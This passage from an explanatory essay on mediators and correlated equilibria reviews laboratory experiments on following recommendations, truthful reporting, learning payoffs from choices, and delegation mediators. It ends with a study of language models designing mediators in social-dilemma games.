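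On the other hand, a favoured player has almost nothing to gain by disobeying in G(10,1), and a subject who thought about the partner's position would have seen that. Pessimism could explain the voluntary rounds only if half the subjects missed this point or gave a lot of weight to a few bad experiences. In games where both explanations predict obedience, refusals fell with practice, from 21 to 2.5 per cent in G(13,7) and from 16 to 5 per cent in G(10,7). It would be odd if the same practice had not reduced doubt in G(10,1).

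The two motives can also reinforce each other. If the partner obeys with probability q, and β is zero, an inequity-averse player follows when

**α ≤ (n − M(1 − q)/q)/(M − n)**

If a player expects their partner to obey 95 per cent of the time, the threshold in G(10,1) drops from 0.11 to 0.05, so even a very mild dislike of being behind is enough to make the player refuse. In G(10,7) it only drops from 2.33 to 2.16. A small doubt about the partner therefore discourages obedience most when the recommendation is already unattractive. The low follow rates in G(10,1) and G(13,1) are most likely due to both doubt and inequity aversion, with inequity aversion contributing more in the later rounds.

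A robot partner that always obeyed, like the one in *Recommended play and correlated equilibria*, would have removed the doubt.

### Asking for a recommendation and then refusing it

In the voluntary rounds, the player who had the choice asked for recommendations 77.9 per cent of the time. The rate ranged from 73 to 84 per cent across the games, with no systematic relation to inequality. This surprised Anbarcı and colleagues, whose model predicted that people would ask less often when the recommended outcomes were more unequal or the unfavoured payoff was lower.

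They suggest that people deciding whether to ask care mostly about having an equal chance, which the coin gives them. They also suggest that people don't foresee how they will feel if they lose. If either is right, a player can sincerely welcome a lottery and then reject its result, and an experimenter who asked the players beforehand whether they accepted the mediator would get a misleading answer.

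Another, less psychological explanation is that players who asked for a recommendation didn't have to follow it. In G(10,1), a player who always plays A would average about 2.6 points after asking for a recommendation. The partner would be told to play B half the time and would follow that recommendation 49.7 per cent of the time, and partners told to play A would occasionally play B anyway. Without recommendations, partners chose B only 15 to 20 per cent of the time, so always playing A would earn between 1.5 and 2 points. (This calculation, too, is not in the paper.) Even a player who won't accept the worse outcome therefore gains by asking, as long as some others will accept it.

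If that is part of the reason, people should be less keen on a device that binds them. Anbarcı and colleagues report that Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta (2018) studied recommendations that players had to follow once they accepted the device, and that subjects typically avoided them. Georgalos and colleagues conjecture that subjects disliked devices with unfair results, even when the procedure was fair.

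Players who asked for a recommendation followed it about as often as partners who received one without asking, so asking doesn't seem to have made them feel especially obliged to follow it. Both groups followed recommendations eight or nine percentage points more often than in the automatic rounds, but the voluntary rounds came later, so the increase may be due to experience.

A player might try to claim the better outcome by declining recommendations, hoping the partner would take this as a sign that they were going to play A. When nobody received recommendations in the voluntary rounds, the players who had declined them chose A more often than their partners in five of the six games. In G(13,7), many pairs coordinated this way. But this behaviour wasn't more common in the more unequal games, so Anbarcı and colleagues doubt that it came mainly from the most inequity-averse players.

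### Inequality and wanting different equilibria

In the Battle of the Sexes, coordination might fail because one player ends up with less than the other or because the players prefer different equilibria. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *The Pizza Night Game*, separated unequal payoffs from this conflict of interest. In their game, a couple must meet at one of two pizzerias without communicating. One of them enjoys pizza more, and so gets a higher payoff wherever they meet, but neither prefers one pizzeria to the other.

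Instead of recommending an equilibrium, Isoni and colleagues gave one of the two a more noticeable label, in a game where payoffs were unequal but the players' interests didn't conflict. They reasoned that if inequality disrupts coordination, players should do as badly in this game as in the Battle of the Sexes, and if conflict of interest disrupts it, they should do as well as when all the payoffs are equal. They found that unequal payoffs didn't interfere with players' use of the labels, and that conflict of interest was the main barrier to coordination.

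This counts against explaining every failure in a Battle of the Sexes by inequity aversion, but it has little bearing on G(10,1). In the example that Isoni and colleagues print, one player gets £13 and the other £8. By the earlier formula, the player who gets £8 would prefer that both get nothing only if their α were above 1.6. That threshold lies between those for G(13,7) and G(10,7), where inequality caused few refusals in the voluntary rounds. An outcome of £13 and £1 might have disrupted the Pizza Night game too.

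A very small conflict of interest can prevent coordination when players have only labels to guide them, as in an experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) that Anbarcı and colleagues discuss. When both equilibria paid each player 5, subjects usually coordinated on the action with the more prominent name. When one player got 5.1 and the other 5, and each preferred a different equilibrium, coordination almost disappeared. Inequity aversion is not a plausible reason, since hardly anyone would give up 5 to avoid being 0.1 behind. Recommendations worked despite much larger payoff differences. In G(10,7), 84 per cent of pairs coordinated with automatic recommendations, probably because explicit advice leaves less doubt about which equilibrium the other player is considering.

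Preferring the other equilibrium can't by itself explain why players refused recommendations in Anbarcı and colleagues' experiment. Holding out for the equilibrium they prefer makes sense only if their partner might give way. So a player who refuses in a single round against an obedient partner must dislike the recommended division, misunderstand the game or wrongly expect the partner to disobey.

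### Unequal chances

The coin in these games is equally likely to favour either player, but a mediator can favour the same player most or all of the time. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, thought that mediators could be quite biased and still be obeyed. He imagined a bystander who steps into a traffic jam and starts directing cars. The bystander can discriminate among the drivers, because even those who wait longest get through sooner than they would if nobody were in charge. Schelling also described the white line down the centre of a road as a mediator, and suggested that it could lie well to one side "before the disadvantaged side finds advantage in denying its authority".

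In theory, a selfish player whose partner follows the mediator's recommendation does better by following it too, however the mediator chose whom to favour. Even a player who is never favoured gets n in every round, which is more than the Mn/(M + n) they would get on average in the mixed equilibrium.

The advantage varies greatly, though. In G(10,7), a player who always accepts the worse outcome earns 7 points a round, compared with 4.1 in the mixed equilibrium. In G(10,1), the player earns 1 compared with 0.9. Schelling's road resembles the first game more than the second, because a driver who ignores the white line risks a collision and gains only a little space. A mediator's authority may be much weaker if a player loses little by refusing and the partner's share is large.

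Kurz, Orland and Posadzy (2017), in *Fairness versus efficiency*, tested a biased device in a Volunteer's Dilemma. Two players each choose whether to volunteer. If at least one volunteers, both get 10 points, but anyone who volunteers loses 5. If neither does, both get nothing. The pure equilibria have exactly one volunteer, and each player would prefer it to be the other. In the mixed equilibrium, each volunteers half the time and expects 5 points.

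The 216 subjects played 30 rounds in Munich, always in the same role but with changing partners, and did not learn the results until the end. A third received no recommendations. Another third had a fair device, which recommended that each player volunteer in half the rounds. For the rest, the device recommended that player 2 volunteer in 27 of the 30 rounds and player 1 in only three. Both players always knew the probabilities and both recommendations.

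| | No device | Fair device | Biased device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that coordinated (%) | 44.7 | 65.7 | 61.9 |
| Recommendations followed (%) | – | 78.7 | 75.4 |
| Average points, player 1 | 5.14 | 6.11 | 7.00 |
| Average points, player 2 | 5.48 | 6.23 | 4.98 |

The bias did not significantly affect coordination or how often players followed recommendations overall. Many more disadvantaged than advantaged players said afterwards that they had felt disadvantaged, but the disadvantaged players followed 82 per cent of their recommendations, compared with 69 per cent for the advantaged players.

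That difference doesn't mean that the disadvantaged players were more willing to obey. Subjects without a device volunteered 61 per cent of the time, so a player who ignored the biased device would still match about 59 per cent of its recommendations in the disadvantaged role and 41 per cent in the other. Actual compliance exceeded those rates by 23 points in the disadvantaged role and 28 points in the other.

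The whole gain from the biased device went to player 1. Player 2 earned half a point less than without a device, although the difference was not statistically significant. Kurz and colleagues are therefore a little generous in calling the device a Pareto improvement, one that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A player can guarantee 5 points in this game by always volunteering, so player 2 earned barely more with the device than they could have secured alone.

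Kurz and colleagues compare their findings with those of Anbarcı and colleagues and suggest that people mind unequal results more than unequal chances. The evidence fits that view, but the two experiments differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the unfavourable action is also the safe one. It pays 5 whatever the partner does, while the favourable action pays 10 or nothing. Subjects followed unfavourable recommendations about 15 percentage points more often than favourable ones, the reverse of what happened in Istanbul. Caution would lead an unfavoured player to follow the recommendation and resentment would lead them to reject it, so resentment could have been present without much visible effect.

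The payoffs, 10 and 5, were also less unequal than in the games where refusal was common. They put the threshold for α at 1, so Fehr and Schmidt's estimates imply that at most a tenth of people would refuse an unfavourable recommendation, even from a fair device. A biased device in G(10,1) would be a more demanding test of whether unequal chances matter.

The bias did affect players' expectations. Of the advantaged players, 61 per cent thought that all or most of their counterparts had followed their recommendations, compared with 75 per cent of those in the same role with the fair device. The advantaged players underestimated how often the disadvantaged players followed. The pessimists among them followed only 41 per cent of their own recommendations, while the optimists followed 87 per cent. The pessimists may have disobeyed because they wrongly expected others to resent the device, so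 a biased mediator could lose the cooperation of the people it favours. But Kurz and colleagues asked about beliefs only after play and didn't pay for accurate answers, so some subjects may have been justifying what they had done.

Other experiments suggest that people sometimes care about unequal chances. Kurz and colleagues report that Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992) found subjects more willing to follow announcements that gave both players equal average payoffs over a session. They also cite an ultimatum game by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in which a lottery chose the offer. People accepted low offers more readily from a fair lottery than from a biased one, but a biased lottery was more acceptable when no fair one was available. The disadvantaged players in Munich had no fair device, and might have followed recommendations less often if they had known that someone had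 chosen the biased device over a fair one.

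## Mediators that do not know what the players want

The experimenters in the earlier studies chose the payoffs, so they could check in advance whether their recommendations formed an equilibrium. Most mediators can't do this, and even in a laboratory the points may be a poor guide to what people want. For example, a player who dislikes falling behind enough to refuse the 1 point in G(10,1) is playing a different game from the one the experimenter wrote down, and the coin toss is not an equilibrium of that game. When someone ignores a recommendation, the mediator may have misjudged what they want.

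A mediator can try to learn what the players want by asking them or by watching which recommendations they follow. Asking is quicker, but players who know their answers will affect the recommendations may have a reason to lie.

### Truthful reports and obedience

In the 1980s, Forges and Myerson extended correlated equilibrium to players with private information. A player's type is what the player privately knows, such as their own preferences or strength. In this extension, each player first reports a type to the mediator in confidence. The mediator then makes private recommendations as before, but the announced probabilities now depend on the reports. The arrangement is a communication equilibrium if, when the others report truthfully and obey, each player does best by doing the same.

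For a player whose true type is t, the condition is

**V(t, obey; t) ≥ V(t′, δ; t)**

Here t′ is any type the player could report, and δ is any plan for responding to recommendations, such as "cooperate whatever the mediator recommends". V(t′, δ; t) is the average payoff of a player of true type t who reports t′ and follows plan δ. The condition covers reports and plans together because a player might gain by lying and then disobeying, even if doing only one of these would not help. If each player has only one possible type, players have nothing to lie about, so only the obedience constraint remains.

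A mediator can easily fail this test. Suppose two parties dispute 100 points. Each is strong or weak with equal probability and knows only their own strength. If they fight, only 70 points survive. A strong party takes all 70 against a weak one, and equally matched parties get 35 each. The mediator recommends an even split if both parties report the same strength, and otherwise 70–30 in favour of the one who reports being strong.

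If everyone tells the truth and accepts, a weak party gets 50 points from a weak opponent and 30 from a strong one, an average of 40. By claiming to be strong, it would get 70 or 50, an average of 60, so weak parties will exaggerate. If they all do, the mediator hears only claims of strength and always recommends an even split. But a strong party that learns nothing about its opponent expects 52.5 points from fighting, so it refuses the 50. The even split would have suited two strong parties, and it fails because the reports were false.

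### A mediator for armed opponents

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, had people play this game with a better mediator, based on a model by Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015). The mediator cannot offer money or enforce a settlement, but it can commit to walking away, in which case the parties fight.

| Reports | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 |
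| One strong, one weak | 70–30 with probability 5/8, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | 50–50 with probability 1/2, otherwise the mediator walks away |

Walking away deters bluffing, because a weak party that claims to be strong may end up fighting a strong opponent and get nothing. Under this rule, a weak party expects 43.75 points whether it claims to be weak or strong.

The even split after unequal reports keeps a strong party who hears "50–50" from knowing whether the opponent claimed to be strong or weak. If everyone is truthful, the opponent is strong with probability 4/7, so fighting is worth 4/7 · 35 + 3/7 · 70, which equals the 50 on offer. A party who knew that the opponent was weak would fight for the 70. If everyone reports truthfully and accepts, 87.5 per cent of disputes end peacefully, more than in any equilibrium in which the parties talk directly. But the weak party's honesty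 and the strong party's obedience both depend on the parties choosing to comply when they are indifferent, as does obedience to "dove" in Cason and Sharma's hawk-dove game.

The 144 subjects, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, changed partners every round. In 20 rounds they sent messages to each other and then made demands, which they received if the demands were compatible. In another 20, a computer mediated using a rule that was displayed throughout. In 20 more, a fellow subject mediated without a fixed rule. The chance of being strong was 1/2 in half the sessions and 1/3 in the rest, where the computer used a different rule that in theory settles 78 per cent of disputes.

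| Chance of being strong | Mediator | Weak players who admitted it (%) | Disputes settled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | None | 31 | 57 |
| 1/2 | Fellow subject | 38 | 50 |
| 1/2 | Computer | 57 | 55 |
| 1/3 | None | 30 | 49 |
| 1/3 | Fellow subject | 49 | 40 |
| 1/3 | Computer | 64 | 46 |

Weak players were much more honest with the computer than with their opponents, as the theory predicts. Strong players usually reported their strength to both. Yet the computer settled no more disputes than the subjects did by themselves.

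Part of the reason is that many weak players still bluffed, so the computer walked away more often than it would have if everyone had been honest. Some players also disobeyed the computer's recommendations. When the chance of being strong was 1/2, strong players who had reported truthfully rejected more than a third of the even splits it recommended. Weak players accepted 89 per cent of their offers of 30.

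The strong players had good reason to be suspicious, so these refusals need not reflect greed. Casella and colleagues prove that if players ever lie, an honest strong player who cares only about points should reject every even split. At the average rates in the experiment, rejecting one was worth about 51 points and accepting it about 47. (They do not report this calculation.) Accepting was worth less than 50 because another strong player might reject the split. Most strong players still accepted even splits, although rejecting them would have earned slightly more points.

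Some of the refusals also don't fit neatly into either kind of failure. When one of two strong players rejects an even split, both get 35 instead of 50. Neither knew the other was strong, and the mediator had deliberately withheld its best evidence. Both would have accepted if they had known, so they had no real conflict over the outcome, and they didn't expect different equilibria either.

A more forgiving rule might work better. The mediator would always recommend 70–30 after unequal reports. After two claims of strength, the mediator would recommend an even split one time in five and otherwise walk away. In theory this settles 80 per cent of disputes instead of 87.5. A strong player who hears "50–50" knows that the opponent also claimed to be strong, but even if weak players bluffed as often as they did in the experiment, fighting would be worth only about 45 points. The strong player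 should therefore accept the 50 if the opponent will. Casella and colleagues mention this rule but didn't test it. It still gives weak players no positive incentive to be honest.

Mediators may still help in some games, despite these poor results. Casella and colleagues report that Blume and colleagues (2019) found more truthful reports and moderately higher payoffs with a mediator in a game where only one side had private information. But Fey and Ramsay (2010) showed that in a very similar model of conflict, a mediator can't improve on direct talk if each party's secret is its own cost of fighting. Concealing a party's strength can make its opponent more willing to settle, because strength affects what both parties get from a fight. A party's private cost of fighting matters to the opponent only through what the party will do.

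### People as designers

A mediator also has to predict what the players will do, which can be difficult even when it knows their payoffs. Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, asked 100 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, to design recommendations for robots. The robots knew the device's probabilities and followed a recommendation only if no other action had a higher expected payoff.

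The students designed a device by colouring the two halves of 24 balls red or blue. The computer would draw a ball and give one half to each robot, and the half's colour was that robot's recommended action. A device earned nothing if either robot would ever disobey it. Otherwise, it earned the average payoff of the robot that did worse, so the best device was fair and efficient. The students had five attempts at each of five games. After a failure, they saw one ball that a robot had disobeyed.

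| Game | Found the best device (%) | Found a device that the robots always obeyed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 79 | 97 |
| Matching Pennies | 73 | 73 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 37 | 37 |
| Chicken, version 2 | 30 | 96 |
| Chicken, version 1 | 18 | 93 |

Matching Pennies is a strictly competitive game in which one player wants the actions to match and the other wants them to differ. Matching Pennies and the Prisoner's Dilemma each have only one correlated equilibrium, so the two figures for each game are the same.

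In both versions of Chicken, the students' most common first attempt was to recommend mutual cooperation every time, although that is not an equilibrium. Only 37 per cent of first attempts in version 1 and 54 per cent in version 2 produced a device that the robots would always obey. By the last attempt, nearly all the students had found one, though many recommended mutual cooperation less often than they could have.

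The students learned much less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where no advice can sustain cooperation because defecting always gives a player a higher payoff. On the fifth attempt, the average device still put only about half its weight on mutual defection. The students could see the payoffs and had no reason to doubt the robots' rationality, yet many kept recommending an outcome that the robots were bound to reject. So someone who recommends a plan because it would benefit everyone may be wrong to blame the players for ignoring it.

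The students who designed these devices had no stake in which robot did better. In a registered follow-up, *Advice in Strategic Environments*, Anufriev and colleagues (2025) planned to pay 100 people a flat amount for any device that the robots always obey, and another 100 according to player 1's payoff alone. The second treatment would show whether people design better devices when they have a stake in one player's payoff. The registry entry gives an end date of December 2025 but lists no results.

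### Working out payoffs from choices

Alanqary, Baba and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games*, study a mediator that doesn't know the players' payoffs and never asks about them. Their motivating examples are online platforms that suggest routes or prices. The mediator knows who the players are and what actions they can take. In each round, it announces a probability distribution and privately recommends an action to each player. It then observes their actions but not their payoffs.

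They consider two models of how players respond. In the best-response model, each player takes the action with the highest expected payoff given the recommendation. In their version of the quantal-response model, a player chooses at random among the actions that are at least as good as the recommended one. Better actions are more likely, and a parameter β measures how strongly the player favours them.

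A platform can infer information about payoffs from a player's choices. In the Chicken game from the worked example, a player who defects gains 2 points if the partner cooperates and loses 3 if the partner defects. The platform recommends cooperation to this player and varies the probability that it told the partner to defect. The player obeys at 1/2 and disobeys at 1/4, so the switching point lies between them. The platform repeatedly tests the midpoint of the remaining interval, halving it each time, so ten tests make it about a thousand times smaller. The tests converge on 2/5, where the expected gain from defecting equals the expected loss, so the platform can infer that the gain and loss are in the ratio 2 to 3.

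Perfectly rational players are harder to learn about when they have more than two actions, because the platform sees only their best action. Suppose a player can choose X, Y or Z, and the other player goes left with probability p. X gives a payoff of 0 and Y gives 3p − 1. Z gives 6p − 3 in one game and 33p − 21 in another. In both games, X is best when p is below 1/3, Y when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and Z when it is above 2/3, so a platform that sees only best responses can't tell the games apart.

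A less careful player would give the difference away. If the platform recommends X when p is 0.6, Z pays 0.6 in the first game but −1.2 in the second. The best action is Y in both, but a quantal-response player will sometimes choose Z in the first game and never in the second. Alanqary and colleagues prove that this kind of imperfect choice is enough to recover the players' incentives in almost any game where no action is weakly dominated, meaning never better and sometimes worse than some other action. The number of observations needed to check whether a player might choose a given action is at most

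**m · e^(βC) · ln(1/δ)**

Here m is the number of actions, C is the largest difference in payoff between two actions, and δ is the acceptable chance of error. If βC rises from 1 to 10, this bound grows by a factor of about 8,000. As players become more rational, their second-best choices become too rare to be useful.

The platform doesn't need to recover all the payoffs to give advice that people will follow. Alanqary and colleagues' main algorithm keeps track of every set of payoffs that fits the choices so far. It picks one near the centre of this range, computes a correlated equilibrium for those payoffs and recommends actions from it. If a player deviates, the algorithm rules out all payoffs under which the observed deviations would not have benefited the player, then repeats the process.

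The platform's regret measures how much players stand to gain from their deviations. Over T rounds, total regret grows no faster than nM log T, where n is the number of players and M is the number of possible combinations of actions. The average per round therefore shrinks towards zero under either model of behaviour. But M grows very quickly with the number of players. Twenty players with two actions each have more than a million combinations, so the guarantee is of little practical use for something like city traffic unless the game has a simpler structure. It also doesn't ensure good outcomes, because the algorithm may settle on any correlated equilibrium, including one that gives everyone a low payoff.

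### What choices leave out

A platform could learn everything that players' choices reveal and still not know whether the players prefer different outcomes. Alanqary and colleagues note that the platform can recover payoffs only up to a change of scale and the addition of amounts that depend only on the other players' actions. These amounts never affect a player's best choice, but they can reverse which of two equilibria the player prefers.

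The Battle of the Sexes shows how much this matters. The last column below adds 10 points to player 1's payoff whenever player 2 chooses Y.

| Outcome | Player 1's original payoff | Player 1's payoff with the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose X | 9 | 9 |
| Both choose Y | 3 | 13 |
| Player 1 chooses X, player 2 chooses Y | 0 | 10 |
| Player 1 chooses Y, player 2 chooses X | 0 | 0 |

In both versions, player 1 gains 9 by matching player 2 at X and 3 by matching at Y, so player 1 responds to every recommendation the same way in each. Player 2 prefers the equilibrium at Y in both, but player 1 prefers X in the original game and Y in the altered one. A platform couldn't find out which game they were playing by watching them, however long it watched, so it couldn't tell which equilibrium was fairer or whether one was better for both. It would have to ask the players, who might exaggerate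 their preferences.

Disobedience is evidence about incentives only if the platform is right about what the players expect. Both models assume that players evaluate a recommendation as if everyone else will obey. If a player in Chicken thinks that the partner follows each recommendation only 80 per cent of the time, the player will switch when the partner's chance of being told to defect is 1/3 instead of 2/5. The platform would then conclude that the possible loss from defecting is twice the possible gain, when it is really one and a half times as large. The main algorithm could make a more lasting mistake, because a deviation caused by doubt can lead it to rule out the true payoffs permanently.

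Confusion can also mislead the people who run a platform. In an online matching experiment, Fiala found that people followed recommendations less often when individual and group interests clashed, but much of the disobedience came from subjects who had misunderstood how the recommendations worked.

Players who realise that the platform is learning from them could also disobey on purpose. Alanqary and colleagues' players consider only the current round, but a patient player might accept some losses now to get better recommendations later. In the Hong Kong experiment, one player insisted on X in every round, and the partner eventually gave in. If a platform treated this insistence as a true preference, it would stop recommending Y, and the stubborn player would get 9 points every time.

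## Mediators that act for the players who authorise them

Even a mediator that knows exactly what the players want can't talk them out of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Take these payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *a* be the probability that the mediator recommends cooperation to both players, and *b* the probability that it recommends cooperation only to player 1. When player 1 hears "cooperate", the obedience constraint is

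**3a + 0b ≥ 5a + 1b**

This simplifies to 0 ≥ 2a + b, and probabilities can't be negative, so *a* and *b* must both be zero. The same argument applies to player 2. The only advice that satisfies both players' constraints is for both to defect, which they would have done anyway.

A delegation mediator acts for players instead of advising them, and what it does for one can depend on whether the other has authorised it too. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, but will defect for a player who delegates alone. Players who don't delegate choose for themselves, as before. Each player now has three options:

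| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 delegates** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Joint delegation is an equilibrium. If one player withdraws, the mediator defects for the other, and the player who withdrew gets at most 1 instead of 3.

A player who delegates also never scores less than one who defects. Both score the same if the partner acts alone, and the player who delegates scores 2 points more if the partner delegates too. Players therefore don't have to trust each other, whereas in Chicken a modest chance that the other player would disobey could make good advice not worth following. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because delegating gains nothing if the partner is certain to act alone. But a player who sees any chance that the partner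 will delegate can expect to score more by delegating.

*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) develops the general idea. Its mediator is reliable and follows a known rule, but can't force players to use it. The paper looks for outcomes that remain stable even when several players can change their plans together. Mutual defection is not stable in this sense, since both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. If both players delegate to the mediator, the outcome is stable because no other combination gives both of them more than 3.

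### A different game

If two players keep defecting until they get a delegation mediator, and then both delegate, the mediator has changed the game by making it impossible to get 5 from a partner who delegates. A shared expectation of cooperation would not have been enough in the original game, because even a player who was sure that the other would cooperate would have defected to get 5. Nor can the players have been aiming at different equilibria, since that game has just one. Their choice to delegate shows only that they prefer 3 to 1, which was already clear from the payoffs.

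Acceptance also does not show that the players agree about the outcome. If both delegate, the mediator could toss a coin to choose between mutual cooperation and an outcome in which only player 2 cooperates. Player 1 would average 4 points and player 2 would average 1.5. Player 2 would still do better to delegate, since refusing yields at most 1, but might resent the terms.

The same difficulty arises in games with several equilibria. In the earlier Chicken game, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Both would then get 7 by delegating, and a player who refused while the other delegated would get at most 3. If two players who had kept defecting against each other accepted this mediator, they might have defected before because they expected different equilibria, or because each was holding out for the 9. They would have reason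 to accept in either case, since holding out no longer works against a partner who delegates.

### Committing before the draw

Moulin and Vial described another kind of commitment in 1978, now called a coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator announces a lottery over outcomes, and each player decides whether to commit to it before learning what it has drawn. The mediator then plays the drawn action for anyone who has committed. A player who refuses chooses an action without seeing the draw. The lottery is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by refusing while the others commit. In the notation of the obedience constraint, this means that for every action d,

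**Σᵣ Σₛ p(r, s) · u(r, s) ≥ Σᵣ Σₛ p(r, s) · u(d, s)**

The difference is the extra sum over r, the player's own part of the draw. An adviser has to make every recommendation worth obeying, but here a good draw can make up for a bad one, because players commit before they know which they will get. Every correlated equilibrium is therefore also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse isn't true.

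This weaker condition still doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If one player refuses, the mediator still plays the drawn action for the other, and the player who refused does best by defecting, whichever action was drawn. The delegation mediator succeeds because it defects on behalf of a player whose partner has refused.

In *Nash vs. Coarse Correlation*, Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta (2020) tested whether people would commit in a game where the weaker condition does help.

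| | Player 2 chooses X | Player 2 chooses Y | Player 2 chooses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 chooses B** | 1, 4 | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses C** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 5 |

The only equilibrium is A and X, which gives each player 3. A lottery that picks AX, BY or CZ with equal probability gives each an average of 3⅓. If the lottery only advised the players, player 2 would respond to "Y" by switching to X and getting 4 instead of 2, and player 1 would respond to "C" by switching to A for the same reason. The lottery works when players can commit to its result, because a player who refuses while the other commits can average at most 2⅔.

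The 264 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Lancaster University, each took part in one of seven treatments lasting 20 rounds. Each point was worth £1, and the experimenters paid each subject for two rounds chosen at random.

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Game alone | 90.2% of pairs played AX |
| Lottery's draws given as optional advice | 89% of pairs played AX when advised to, and 67% when advised to play BY or CZ |
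| Option to commit, changing partners | Both players committed in 6.5% of pairs |
| Option to commit, fixed partner | Both players committed in 9.2% of pairs |
| Option to commit, four versions of the payoffs | Both players committed in 4.6% of pairs |
| Paired lottery, no game | Subjects chose the lottery 66.0% of the time |
| Individual lottery, no game | Subjects chose the lottery 70.9% of the time |

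In the main commitment treatment, individual players committed 22 per cent of the time, and less often as the session went on. Both players refused in 64 per cent of pairs, and 78 per cent of those pairs then played AX.

The last two treatments offered the same lottery without a game. In one, subjects chose between £3 for certain and an equal chance of £2, £3 or £5. In the other, they chose for themselves and a partner between £3 each and a lottery that might give one of them £5 and the other £2. The computer carried out the choice of one member of the pair. Subjects usually took the lottery in both treatments, so most evidently didn't mind the risk or the possible inequality.

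Georgalos and colleagues say players may have refused because they dislike random devices and unequal results, but they favour an explanation based on risk dominance, as when players of the stag hunt settle for hares because it is safer. A player who commits while the partner plays A or X averages only 1⅔. Given the payoffs, committing is worthwhile only if the partner commits with probability at least 2/3. At the actual rate of 22 per cent, a player would have earned about 0.9 fewer points a round by committing if everyone who refused had played A or X.

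Subjects had reason to doubt that their partners would commit. Only about two-thirds of choices favoured the lottery when no partner could refuse it, so even if everyone who preferred the lottery had committed, committing would barely have broken even. On this account, refusing to commit is a selection failure in the enlarged game, because both players would average more if both committed, but neither can count on the other to do so.

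The evidence that doubt held subjects back is mixed. They were about 16 percentage points more likely to commit if their opponent had committed in the previous round, which fits that explanation. But fixed partners had 20 rounds to build trust and hardly did better than strangers. Georgalos and colleagues acknowledge that this could mean reducing strategic uncertainty doesn't matter.

The mediator could have removed the risk by playing A or X for anyone who committed alone. Committing would then have given a player at least as high a payoff as refusing and playing the equilibrium.

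### Language models that design their own mediators

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *CoopEval* that this kind of protection works in any one-shot game with an outcome that every player prefers to one of the game's Nash equilibria. The mediator plays the preferred outcome if everyone delegates, and otherwise plays the equilibrium actions for the players who did delegate. Universal delegation is then an equilibrium. They also tested whether language models would use such mediators in four games where selfish players end up with less than they could all have had.

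- *Prisoner's Dilemma.* Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player nothing.
- *Public Goods.* Three players each decide whether to put a point into a common pot. The pot grows by half, and all three share it equally.
- *Traveler's Dilemma.* Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets it minus 2.
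- *Trust.* One player decides whether to invest more with a second player, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

The models, from 2024 and 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which was run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels such as A0 and A1. Every combination of models played each game three times.

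The models designed the mediators themselves. Each proposed a rule specifying which single action the mediator would play for all delegators, depending on how many there were. The models then voted for as many proposals as they liked, and the one with the most votes became the mediator, with ties broken at random. After seeing the winning rule, each model chose whether to delegate or act alone. It could also assign a probability to each option and let the computer draw one.

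Tewolde and colleagues compared mediators with repeated play, reputations and contracts. If all players sign a contract, they agree to pay each other depending on what they do. The table shows the models' average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 100 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games come from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

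| Game | No mechanism | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 83 | 84 |
| Public Goods | 3 | 47 | 88 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 6 | 67 | 71 |
| Trust | 9 | 81 | 78 |
| *Average* | 7 | 70 | 80 |

Repeated play scored 59 on average, and the two versions of reputation scored 32 and 23.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Public Goods game, these figures are also cooperation rates, because each act of cooperation adds the same amount to the players' total payoff. With a mediator, the share of cooperative actions rose from 10 to 83 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 3 to 47 per cent in the Public Goods game. Delegation rates can differ from these figures, because a model can cooperate without delegating and a badly designed mediator can defect even if everyone delegates.

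With a mediator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two versions of Gemini each earned 85 to 87 per cent of the possible gain across the four games. GPT-5.2 earned 76 per cent, Qwen3-30B 58 per cent and GPT-4o only 24 per cent. Tewolde and colleagues report that Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o often failed to delegate to the winning mediator, and say this is why contracts did better overall.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. With mediators, the average payoff rose to the full cooperative level. It rose because the mix of models changed, not because any model learned to delegate.

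### Why a model might refuse

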